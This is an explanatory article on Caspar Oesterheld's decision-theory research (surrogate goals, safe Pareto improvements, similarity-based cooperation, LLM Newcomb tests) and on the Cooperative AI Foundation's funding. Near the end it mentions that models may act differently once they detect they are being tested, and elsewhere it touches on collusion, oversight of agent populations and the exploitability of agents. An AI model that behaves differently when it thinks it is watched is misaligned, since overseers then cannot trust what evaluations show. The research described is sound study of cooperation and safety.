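Bob has more obvious options, but Oesterheld explained on AXRP why they often fail. Bob could commit his agent never to give in. But Alice could commit to ignoring such commitments, and the race to commit first would push both to decide while they know as little as possible. Bob could also pay Alice to leave him alone, but they would have to agree on a price, which is another bargaining problem. A surrogate goal doesn't require anyone to judge who has the stronger claim.

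### Safe Pareto improvements

With Conitzer's help, Oesterheld looked for the general principle behind surrogate goals. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who each delegate a game to a representative they trust to play it well. By default, each player tells the representative to play the original game as well as possible. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to these instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as under the default. It is "safe" because the players do not have to guess how their representatives would have played. This is useful in games with several equilibria, where game theory often cannot predict which one, if any, the players will reach.

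One example is a demand game in which two countries dispute a territory and each lets a commission decide how to act. By default, each commission either sends troops to claim the territory or holds back. Suppose the whole territory is worth 4 and half of it is worth 2, while war is worth −6 to each country. Each country then tells its commission to send a person with a flag instead of troops, and to treat a meeting between two flag-bearers as just as bad as war. In reality, the countries will split the territory if two flag-bearers meet.

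| Commissions' choices | Value to A and B with troops | Value the commissions use with flags | Real value with flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim | −6, −6 | −6, −6 | 2, 2 |
| Only A claims | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Only B claims | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Neither claims | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

The commissions see the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. If A would have claimed the territory and B would have held back, nothing changes. If both would have claimed it, each country gets 2 instead of −6. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission claims with probability one quarter, so the chance of a clash is 1 in 16, and using flags raises each country's expected payoff from 1.5 to 2. The countries don't need to know this probability to prefer flags, because neither does worse with flags in any row of the table.

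The argument assumes that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country also needs to know that the other has changed its instructions. The countries could use contracts that take effect only if the other side adopts a matching one, which is a program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked whether this only moves the bargaining to a new question, since there are many possible safe improvements. The countries could agree, for example, that A gets everything if two flags meet. Both would still prefer that to war, but B would rather split the territory. Oesterheld replied that a country gains even from the version it likes least, provided that conflict is worse for it than conceding everything. This is a good answer when the alternative is war, but it fails when conflict does little damage. If a clash still left each country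 with a payoff of 1, B would do better to risk it than to accept 0.

Vojtěch Kovařík's more serious objection was that the option of a surrogate goal may change how people choose their representatives. Someone choosing among AI systems has a reason to hire a tougher negotiator if any threat against it will be harmless. A rival who suspects this might ignore the surrogate goal and threaten the original target. Oesterheld accepts that the method does not work in such cases, but thinks it can work if the rival can see how the same system behaves when no surrogate goal is available.

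Oesterheld and Conitzer presented the work at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS in 2021, when both were at Duke, and published a journal version in October 2022. Several papers have extended it since. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), players submit programs that can "renegotiate", replacing a wasteful outcome with a better one if both programs allow it. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld study promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use certain actions. They also show that deciding whether a safe improvement exists can be computationally very hard. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* appeared in November 2026.

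A citation, as well as Oesterheld's memory, supports the link between the conversation with Baumann and these papers. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), which he worked on with funding from the Future of Life Institute fellowship, cites Baumann's 2017 text.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In the demand game, everyone knows the payoffs and the flag is an obvious substitute for troops. Real threats come in ordinary language, and an agent has to recognise which ones fall under its surrogate goal. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this. The co-authors included Jesse Clifton, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, and Conitzer.

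They built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers sampled each model's response 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in to each kind of threat. A perfect implementation would give in to both equally often.

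The simplest method was a prompt explaining the surrogate goal. Another was to fine-tune a model on examples in which it answered surrogate and ordinary threats alike. The other two used three separate calls to a model. The first call checked for a surrogate threat, the second rewrote it as an ordinary one, and the third answered the rewritten version without any sign that the original had been different. For one of these methods, the researchers also fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

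Fine-tuning and a version of the three-step method worked about equally well, and both worked far better than the prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, since a model that finds no surrogate threat answers the original question. The prompt and fine-tuning caused strong unwanted changes in some models and on some tests.

In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. This problem was unrelated to surrogate goals, but the researchers had to instruct the models not to give in to pointless threats before they could test anything else. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, and by the time the paper appeared, that model was far behind the best ones. The experiment shows that a surrogate goal can work in ordinary language, but not how reliably a current agent would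 keep to one against a real opponent looking for weaknesses.

### Paying for good advice

Oesterheld came upon surrogate goals more or less by accident, but he began another line of work by asking how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT). MIRI's logical induction seemed a promising start because it handles uncertainty about one's own computations. But Scott Garrabrant had pointed out in 2017 that an agent cannot simply use a logical inductor's probabilities to maximise expected utility. The agent would need probabilities for what would happen if it took actions it is not going to take.

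Logical induction resembles a prediction market, so Oesterheld turned to academic research on such markets and found essentially the same difficulty there. Suppose a company asks an expert which of two products to launch, always follows the advice, and pays for accurate forecasts. The expert thinks product A has a 60% chance of success and product B a 10% chance. Under a standard rule that pays 1 minus the squared error, an honest forecast earns 0.76 on average for A and 0.91 for B, whose outcome is easier to predict, so the expert earns more by recommending the worse product.

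As *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) explains, the general problem is that the advice determines what the company can observe. Researchers had already shown that a company can give strict incentives for honest forecasts about every option if it chooses partly at random, so that each option has some chance of being chosen. Oesterheld did not think this would help him build an EDT agent, presumably because an act chosen by a random device is no longer evidence about what a predictor foresaw.

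He and Conitzer instead developed decision scoring rules, under which the expert's reward is proportional to what the company earns from the option it chose. *Decentralised Update Selection with Semi-Strategic Experts* (2022) describes the solution this way. If success is worth $1 million and the expert receives 1% of it, the expert expects $6,000 from recommending A and $1,000 from recommending B, so it recommends A. The company can also learn how good the expert thinks A is by offering such shares at a range of prices, because the expert will buy only at prices below what it expects a share to pay. This work led to the "decision auction", in which several experts bid for the right to choose.

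### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld then returned to his original question with Abram Demski, who was at MIRI. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces one decision after another and sees only the reward from the option it takes. It consults a list of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward between 0 and 1. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to satisfy two conditions:

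- Its own estimates of its reward are not too high on average in the long run.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent keeps testing it, and goes on rejecting it only if the total of (reward − promise) over those tests falls without limit.

An auction can meet both conditions. Each hypothesis has an account of virtual money and bids the reward it promises, up to what it can afford. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money and soon cannot bid enough to win.

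Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem in every round. The predictor is nearly always right, so taking one box brings a reward of 0.9 and taking both brings 0.1. A hypothesis that recommends one box and bids 0.9 breaks even each time it wins. A hypothesis that recommends both boxes must bid more than 0.9 to beat it, and then loses more than 0.8. The agent therefore learns to take one box, as EDT recommends, without calculating what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

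Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in every round, since a good one might have had bad luck at the start. In one version, hypothesis number *i* receives 1/(*n* × *i*²) in round *n*, so the first hypothesis gets about 14 units over a million rounds. If that is the hypothesis that recommends taking both boxes, it has enough for fewer than 20 wins of this kind. The agent never stops making such mistakes, but they become rarer over time.

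The theory covers several problems that standard decision theory cannot handle. In one, the agent chooses between a safe option that pays one half and a risky option that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the safe option and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always want to do the opposite, so no consistent agent of that kind exists. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the safe option. In another problem, the agent chooses between a guaranteed payment of *x* and a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1. If the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance, it learns to bet when *x* is below one half and to take the payment when *x* is above it.

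The main academic alternative judges a learner by its regret, meaning how much more it could have earned by following the best of its experts. Oesterheld objects to this standard with an example involving two boxes. Someone puts $1 million in each of them for every percentage point of probability that an agent gives to choosing the left box, then adds one extra dollar to the right box. An agent that always chooses left gets $100 million. But its regret grows by a dollar each time, so a learner that minimises regret eventually always chooses right and gets $1. The example is far-fetched, but Oesterheld thinks it matters because players in a game also try to predict each other and respond.

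When two boundedly rational inductive agents play each other, they can settle on any outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee for itself with a fixed action. They can therefore learn to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but the theorem does not imply that they will. Oesterheld told AXRP that exact copies would end up cooperating, because a hypothesis that wins by recommending defection in one agent also wins in the other. If the hypotheses can act differently in the two agents, cooperation breaks down. In his experiments, which used fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect.

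Like logical induction, the theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had made the same complaint about MIRI's earlier papers. But the auction needs much less computation than logical induction's market. It only has to find the highest bid, so it takes barely more time than running the hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether it could help anyone build better real systems.

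There is strong evidence that MIRI influenced the theory. One of the three authors worked at MIRI, and all three write that logical induction partly inspired their theory. They presented it at TARK, a conference on reasoning about rationality and knowledge, where Garrabrant and colleagues had presented work in 2017. The people they thank include Sam Eisenstat, who had attended a MIRI workshop, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Nisan Stiennon and Johannes Treutlein, who had received grants from the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund.

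### Cooperating with similar programs

Oesterheld believes that one should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. His third idea was to extend this to opponents that are merely similar. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, which he wrote with Treutlein, Conitzer and others, appeared at NeurIPS in 2023. In the paper's setting, each player submits a program that receives only a number measuring how different the two programs are. This requires far less openness than program equilibrium does.

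In the simplest version, each program is a single threshold. A program cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than its threshold, and otherwise defects. The observed difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player, mutual defection 1, defecting alone 4, and cooperating alone 0. If both players submit a threshold of 1, they always cooperate and get 3. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, its own program cooperates 80% of the time and the other's 90%. That player's expected payoff falls to 2.9, so it has no reason to deviate.

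Whether the players can fully cooperate depends on how the noise is distributed. If it is uniform between zero and some maximum, full cooperation remains possible however large the maximum is. But if it follows a bell curve centred on zero, and each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 3 from defecting while the other cooperates, the players defect at least half the time in equilibrium, even when the noise is tiny.

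If the measure of difference is artificial enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, even a very unequal one. A more natural measure treats the two players alike and never rates another program as closer than an exact copy. Under conditions like these, in games like the prisoner's dilemma, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. Having less information about each other can therefore make bargaining easier, because it rules out many of the unequal outcomes the players might otherwise fight over.

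The measure also has to reflect how similarly two programs approach the game they are playing. They might share 99% of their code and differ only in the part that decides whether to cooperate.

The researchers tested the idea on neural networks in a harder prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating meant computing one complicated function and defecting meant computing another. Each player scored −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both defected. The networks took turns learning the best response to each other. When they started from random settings, they learned to defect in essentially all 26 runs and scored −5.257 on average. Neither network had an incentive to start cooperating with similar opponents, because doing so raises its score only if its opponent already does the same.

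To get past this, the researchers first trained each network separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents, a method they call "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random". When the networks later learned against each other, they reached an equilibrium with some cooperation in 26 of 28 runs. The average score over all runs was about −2.77, somewhat closer to full cooperation than to mutual defection. But in the worst of the 26 successful runs, one player scored −4.854, barely better than if both had defected.

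The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage of training, then quickly lost part of that cooperation in the second. Oesterheld attributes this to the networks reducing their cooperation too slowly as the difference grew, so that a network could defect a little more than its opponent without losing much. Once one network had become less cooperative even towards exact copies, the other had no way to restore its cooperation. The researchers also tried a more sophisticated method called LOLA, in which each learner considers how its choices affect what the other learns, but it worked less reliably.

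In the acknowledgements, Oesterheld and Conitzer thank the Cooperative AI Foundation, Polaris Ventures and a fund belonging to the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Center on Long-Term Risk provided computing power, and the Future of Life Institute supported both Oesterheld and Treutlein.

Researchers at FOCAL have since tested the idea on language models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. Six of them always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the change occurred by 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven cases out of ten, but never at 100%. The researchers took ten samples for each decision, so small differences mean little, but the differences described here are large.

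Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium for such players. Suppose both are cooperating, and each believes that if it switched to defecting, the other would switch too with probability *b* and otherwise keep cooperating. If the payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting alone and 1 for mutual defection, the expected payoff from switching is *b* + 3(1 − *b*), or 3 − 2*b*. Neither player expects to gain by switching if *b* is at least one half.

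More worryingly, some models responded to the similarity score even when it was random noise. An agent that cooperates whenever someone tells it the other player is similar would be easy to exploit, so the method depends on a measurement that both sides can trust.

### Asking which program to submit

Much of this work addressed a different question from the usual one on LessWrong, which was what an agent should do when it finds itself facing a copy or a predictor. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, two people each choose a program to submit, and ordinary game theory applies to that choice. As with program equilibrium, a causal decision theorist can accept the analysis. Oesterheld told AXRP that this outside perspective was a surprisingly successful trick for avoiding the very hard philosophical question of how to reason when others can read one's mind.

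Safe Pareto improvements also involve the outside view, since people change their representatives' instructions before the game starts. Filan asked whether this was a roundabout way to arrive at functional decision theory, whose followers are supposed to act as they would have committed themselves to act. Oesterheld thought it might be, and suggested that an ideal agent of that kind might not need a surrogate goal. But he added that nobody has fully specified what such theories recommend when several agents interact, especially in games with many equilibria.

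Bounded inductive rationality is an exception, because the agent itself has to learn what to do. The outside view also had precedents. The 2023 paper credits the philosopher David Gauthier with a similar change of perspective in 1989, and Soares and Fallenstein had discussed when a programmer should make a copied program cooperate. Oesterheld and his co-authors added theorems and experiments that reviewers could check. To get these, they gave up a direct answer to the forum's question, because knowing which program to submit doesn't settle what an agent should do if nobody chose its program with copies in mind.

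Oesterheld has said that an academic career also requires him to do work aimed at publication, which may be interesting without being important. He did not name any papers. ML Anthology lists 12 of his papers at major AI conferences between 2021 and 2025, nine of them written with Conitzer. Some are close to the forum's questions, while others cover topics such as how hard it is to compute equilibria when players forget their earlier moves. Publication also brought the forum's ideas to people who would never have read a forum post about them. Surrogate goals were an informal proposal for about four years before AAMAS accepted the paper that formally defined them.

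### Newcomb's problem for language models

In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues began putting the forum's questions to AI systems. They created a dataset, now called DTBench, of questions about Newcomb-like problems. It includes capability questions, which have a correct answer, such as what EDT would recommend in a given case, and attitude questions about what the model itself would do. They found that more capable models tended to give answers that favoured EDT over causal decision theory (CDT).

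One possible explanation was that all models lean towards EDT equally, but better ones are better at working out what it recommends. The researchers tested this by comparing answers to both types of question about the same scenario. A model's general capability still predicted its attitude after they accounted for how well it understood that scenario, so this explanation was not enough.

Their later figures show a correlation of about 0.8 between capability and a preference for EDT across all the models tested, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation is 0.97 for Anthropic's models alone and 0.55 for OpenAI's. Nobody knows the cause. Commenters have suggested that developers train on text influenced by LessWrong, that some companies train on Claude's output, or that models learn the preference from training with other agents. Among Anthropic's flagship models, capability also correlates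 almost perfectly with release date, so the cause could be anything that changed steadily from one model to the next.

The results do not show that models prefer EDT to MIRI's theories, functional and updateless decision theory. All three theories recommend the same choice on most of the questions, and models asked outright usually say they prefer one of MIRI's. Their answers also depend on the wording. One tester found that Claude Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem by default, but only one when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

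Anthropic has used the dataset in its evaluations. Kundu and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding for Claude Opus 4.7 that greater capability went with attitudes "more favorable to EDT", and they credit Oesterheld and colleagues with finding the trend first. Anthropic reported the same pattern for Claude Fable 5, whose *System Card* came out in June 2026. These evaluations are better evidence than a citation that the questions reached an AI developer, because the company spent its own time on them.

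In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that model's documentation, Cooper examined the cases where Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Excluding 16 questions that were poor tests of attitude, there were 17 such cases, and functional decision theory gave the same answer as EDT in 13 of them. One of the poor tests asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that a new agent will learn to behave as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times. The scoring counts this as support for CDT, but a model could prefer EDT and still answer that no warning is required.

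Oesterheld now works at Redwood Research on improving models' reasoning about questions, such as Newcomb's problem, where nobody can verify the answer and progress depends on argument. According to MATS, he has done much of this work with Anthropic.

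## The Cooperative AI Foundation and its main funder

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and Polaris Ventures both helped fund Oesterheld and Conitzer's work on similar programs. Polaris Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures, also committed the $15 million with which CAIF began in 2021, slightly more than all of Open Philanthropy's general grants to MIRI combined. Unlike those grants, which supported a single organisation, CAIF's money goes to researchers at many universities, so decision theory has had to compete with other subjects for a share.

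### A funder with three names

The funder started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and later Macroscopic Ventures. *Polaris Ventures*, a 2023 EA Forum entry written by the forum's users rather than the funder, lists the funder's fields as artificial intelligence, decision theory, game theory, population ethics, peace and conflict studies, and cause prioritisation (the study of which problems most deserve money and effort). CERR's interest in decision theory therefore seems to have been more explicit than Open Philanthropy's.

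CERR's wealth rose and fell quickly. According to earlier versions of the EA Forum entry, its equity was about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in assets that were hard to sell. By July 2022 it had around $200 million. The $15 million that CERR announced for CAIF in May 2021 was about 4% of its equity at the end of that month, but would have been a third of its equity in late 2020. In September 2021 CERR also committed $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University to help set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL).

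CERR also invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, according to EA Forum's *Anthropic*. Jaan Tallinn led the first, which raised $124 million, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second, which raised $580 million. No available record shows how much CERR invested. The investment gives CERR a financial interest in a company whose models some of its grantees study.

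Macroscopic Ventures also supports the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR's *Transparency* lists Macroscopic Ventures among its institutional donors but doesn't give amounts. Even with a wealthy donor, CLR had to cut its budget significantly in 2023 because of a funding shortfall.

Macroscopic Ventures gave around $30 million in grants in 2025, according to the EA Forum's April 2026 entry *Macroscopic Ventures*. The funder's own listing on the nonprofit jobs site Idealist, also titled *Macroscopic Ventures*, reports a team of 14 and up to $100 million a year in grants and investments combined. The forum entry lists its aims as reducing the risk of conflict, for example through cooperative AI, stopping malevolent or fanatical people from misusing AI, and improving the welfare of AI systems. The Idealist listing adds animal welfare. Neither lists decision theory as an aim, though the funder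 could still support it as part of cooperative AI.

### Two starting points in 2020

Cooperative AI has two main origins, both from 2020. One is Clifton's agenda for CLR, which covered conflict between AI systems and ended with questions about decision theory. The other is *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which researchers mostly from DeepMind and universities prepared for a NeurIPS workshop.

*Open Problems* treats cooperation as something that agents can be better or worse at. It names four things they need to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitments and institutions. Two trading programs, for example, might miss a deal that would benefit both because neither can identify the other's goals, they have no reliable way to exchange offers, neither can bind itself to keep its word, or no court or rating system punishes cheats. Researchers can study each problem among humans, machines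 or organisations whose interests conflict a little or a lot. They can also study it from the perspective of one participant or of a planner who cares about everyone.

A machine learning researcher could start on any of these problems without having heard of Newcomb's problem. Each ability helps by changing what the other party knows or what it will do in response, so causal decision theory can easily explain its value. *Open Problems* gave the field its name, a list of tasks suited to existing methods, and an audience at a major conference. It also connected AI to research on cooperation in other sciences.

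Clifton's agenda contributed the decision theory and a stronger focus on threats, failed bargaining and very bad outcomes. The difference was partly one of emphasis, since *Open Problems* also covers commitment and warns that better cooperation within a group can mean exclusion or coercion for others. CAIF later adopted a version of this concern. It wants to fund "differential progress", meaning more progress on abilities that reliably make people better off than on those that are just as useful for harm. CAIF gives the example of commitment, which lets an agent keep a beneficial agreement but also makes its threats credible.

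In CAIF's 2025 report on multi-agent risks, Hammond and colleagues combine the two approaches. They describe three ways groups of AI systems can fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors, including commitment problems, information asymmetries, selection pressures and network effects. Conflict and commitment were central to Clifton's agenda. None of the ten headings is about how an agent should reason when its choice is correlated with another agent's, although that could affect all three kinds of failure.

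### Trustees and advisors

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, lead author of *Open Problems*, and colleagues announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) in a *Nature* commentary on 4 May 2021. An archived CAIF page lists Dafoe, Eric Horvitz, Gillian Hadfield, Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly as prospective trustees. Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Hadfield is a legal scholar who works on AI. Amodei, who had advised Open Philanthropy on its review of MIRI, was by then running Anthropic.

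Amodei and Donnelly are not on the current board. The other three are still on it, along with Thore Graepel of Google DeepMind, Taiwan's first digital minister Audrey Tang, and Jesse Clifton. Clifton, who wrote CLR's agenda, is now also a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's main funder. Conitzer advises the foundation.

*Open Problems* is even better represented. Of its eight authors, Dafoe and Graepel are trustees, and Joel Leibo, Edward Hughes and Kate Larson are advisors. The money came from a funder close to CLR, but the foundation drew much of its scientific leadership from DeepMind and the universities. This may help explain what it later funded.

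### Seventeen grants

The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 grants in December 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation published five more by July 2025, the last five in this table:

| Recipient | Years | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer, Carnegie Mellon | 2021–2025 | $500,000 | Setting up FOCAL; foundations of decision and game theory |
| Jakob Foerster and Christian Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | 2021–2023 | £166,370 | Machine learning among several agents |
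| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | 2023–2024 | $134,175 | Contest in cooperating with unfamiliar partners |
| Akbir Khan, University College London | 2023 | £10,000 | Influencing how opponents learn |
| Joseph Halpern, Cornell | 2023–2025 | $123,682 | Defining and signalling intentions |
| Wolfram Barfuss, Bonn | 2023–2025 | €172,000 | How cooperation emerges in large groups |
| Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes, Harvard | 2024 | $140,000 | Leaders that commit to a strategy first |
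| Ariel Procaccia, Harvard | 2024–2025 | $233,264 | Combining many people's preferences |
| Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | 2024–2025 | $500,000 | How people judge helping and hindering |
| Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine, Washington and Berkeley | 2023–2025 | $450,000 | Negotiation by language models |
| Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman, Michigan | 2024–2026 | $347,424 | Measuring how cooperative agents are |
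| Max Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | 2024–2026 | $293,574 | How cooperative norms emerge |
| Eugene Vinitsky, New York University | 2024–2025 | $150,974 | Adapting quickly to new teams |
| Mia Taylor, CLR | 2025–2026 | £74,344 | How models acquire goals such as spite |
| Sophia Hatz, Uppsala | 2025–2026 | SEK 639,830 | Measuring the ability to coerce |
| Finale Doshi-Velez, Harvard | 2024–2027 | $213,707 | AI support for humanitarian negotiators |
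| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 2025 | SEK 373,000 | Risks to international security |

At recent exchange rates, the first 12 grants come to about $3.1 million and all 17 to about $3.7 million, a quarter of the original commitment. CAIF had made four other grants in 2025 that it had not published by July.

The two grants from 2021 went to new labs. FOCAL was to study the foundations of cooperative AI, while Foerster's lab at Oxford worked on agents that must account for how other agents learn. Decision theory appears in the summary of only one of the 17 grants, FOCAL's, which makes up a little under a seventh of the total funding.

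A few other grants are on related subjects. Halpern is looking for a definition of intent that covers groups as well as individuals. Joint intent has to build on what each agent believes about the others' intentions and future actions, which is also a problem for agents that predict each other. Gerstenberg and Sadigh simulate what would have happened otherwise to explain how people judge others' behaviour, rather than to tell an agent how to choose. Khan studied opponent shaping, a group of methods that includes LOLA. These methods don't require evidential or logical reasoning, because a learner's influence on what its opponents learn is causal.

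Two CAIF grants went to people whose earlier funding also came from this circle. The CLR Fund had already paid for Wellman's group at Michigan to study bargaining agents. CAIF gave the group a larger grant for a broader purpose, to develop a standard way to measure cooperation by its results. CAIF also funded CLR, where much of the work on evidential cooperation had begun, but the grant was for an experiment on language models. The experiment tests whether examples of spiteful or other goals in training data make a model more likely to acquire those goals during later reinforcement learning.

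Conitzer, Foerster, Jaques and Khan, who led four of the first 12 projects, are now advisors or affiliates of CAIF. Their grants account for more than a third of the money on that list. They may have taken on these roles after receiving the grants, and experts with no such ties are hard to find in a small field. CAIF has since told applicants that outside reviewers will play an important part when an advisor or affiliate applies.

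### What the foundation asks for

CAIF began a regular grant programme in 2024. It held four rounds that year and funded three proposals, for a total of about £660,000, according to its *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*. It asked for revisions to two more, worth about £170,000. So the foundation had money available but found few proposals it was ready to support.

For 2025 the foundation gave applicants a more specific list of research areas. The two high priorities were understanding and evaluating abilities relevant to cooperation, and doing the same for tendencies. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025* also lists incentives for AI agents to cooperate, AI that helps people to cooperate, collusion, and the control of changing networks of agents. A researcher could fit some decision theory into these areas, for instance by testing how a model behaves towards a copy of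 itself, but a proposal to develop a theory of rational choice would have been harder to fit.

Two pieces of guidance in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* also made theoretical work less likely to be funded. CAIF gave an example of less relevant research: theory with very restrictive assumptions, which was unlikely to apply to real advanced systems. This would count against results that need unlimited proof searches or a shared oracle, though not against all formal work. CAIF also considered work on agents with identical objectives much less likely to have a large impact, because it thought the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives. This category includes the theorem about symmetric teams by Emmons and colleagues, who had thanked CAIF for funding.

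These rules are reasonable for a foundation that wants to influence real systems, but they favour research whose relevance is clear in advance. CAIF also asks whether someone else would do the work anyway. Decision theory should score well on that criterion, since few other funders pay for it.

### Fellowships and training

The doctoral fellowships leave more room for individual interests. CAIF chose its first 16 fellows for 2025 from 177 applicants. CAIF's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* identifies two of them, Emanuel Tewolde and Ratip Emin Berker, as Conitzer's students at FOCAL. A third, Nathaniel Sauerberg, had been a summer fellow at CLR and a visitor at FOCAL, and later wrote the paper on verifiable promises with Oesterheld. Two more had Stuart Russell as a supervisor, and their subjects were closer to CHAI's usual work on human preferences and on agents that learn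 together.

CAIF chose 14 fellows for 2026 from 240 applications. Fellows get yearly budgets for conferences and computing, and those ranked in the top 1% of applicants can also receive up to $40,000 a year towards living costs for up to three years. One fellow, Matīss Apinis, a master's student in Latvia, works directly on the questions that interested LessWrong. Apinis has developed tests of how language models handle Newcomb-like problems and uncertainty about where or when they are. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, Apinis describes these properties as largely unmeasured, despite their importance for safety. Most of the other fellows study subjects such as collusion, negotiation or collective decisions.

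CAIF also held summer schools in 2025 and 2026 and has paid for places on other organisations' programmes. It gave $34,147 to support two scholars at MATS, an alignment training programme, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. One scholar measured how much power language model agents can gain over their environment, and the other studied how well models can judge their own knowledge and predict that of others. CAIF supports a cooperative AI track at the PIBBSS fellowship, which compares intelligence in natural and artificial systems. A fellow there studied whether norms of cooperation spread among language models in economic games.

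In 2026 CAIF provided funding and research oversight for a fellowship in Cape Town, with AI Safety South Africa, the University of Cape Town and the organisation behind PIBBSS. CAIF's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* names Akash Kundu as a fellow and Berker as an assistant mentor. Kundu and Tewolde led the study of whether language models cooperate with similar models, so CAIF has supported both lead researchers on a project that came from Oesterheld's decision theory, which its list of research grants alone would not show.

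### The 2026 call

On 11 June 2026 CAIF announced a fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. The maximum is more than twice the total of the 17 grants. The partners did not announce how much each would contribute. Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 for exploratory projects or up to $1 million for more ambitious ones, and projects would last one or two years.

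The subject is the safety of large numbers of AI agents that belong to different people and companies. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* sets out four priority areas:

- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic environments for testing, such as virtual marketplaces and workflows that involve several organisations.
- **The science of agent networks:** how groups of agents acquire abilities that no member has, and how networks fail or become volatile.
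- **Agent infrastructure:** whether the protocols that agents use for identity, reputation and commitment hold up under stress.
- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor large populations of agents in use and limit the harm they do together.

Applicants also had to explain why commercial interests would not solve their problem anyway. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the partners say they were inspired by three recent works, one from Google DeepMind, one from ARIA and the report by Hammond and colleagues. They also credit 13 earlier works, including Clifton's agenda, *Open Problems* and a 2023 paper by Conitzer and Oesterheld. The field's official history still includes both of its origins, but decision theory is not one of the priority areas.

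Applications closed in early August, and the partners planned to choose the winners in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog had listed no awards by 26 October.

The foundation previously had a managing director, David Norman, and a research director, Lewis Hammond. On 8 September it announced its first chief executive, Brigit Goebelbecker, who was to start in October. Goebelbecker had spent two years as a strategist at the UK AI Security Institute, which grew from dozens to hundreds of staff in that time (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Hadfield, who chairs the board, said this was the moment for CAIF to "accelerate and scale its efforts". The appointment suggests the board wanted someone who could manage growth, but it is not evidence of a change in research priorities.

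### Absorbed or left behind

Decision theory may have become a normal part of a larger field, or the field may have moved away from it as funding grew.

The best evidence that the field absorbed it is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a November 2025 post by Cecilia Elena Tilli, who helps run the grant programme. Tilli argues that having language models play the prisoner's dilemma reveals little about how advanced agents will behave. The games are too simple, and models have probably seen them in training. A model may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its goals, or because it has detected that it is being tested. Tilli therefore proposes testing separate properties of agents and studying how each affects the results of interactions between agents.

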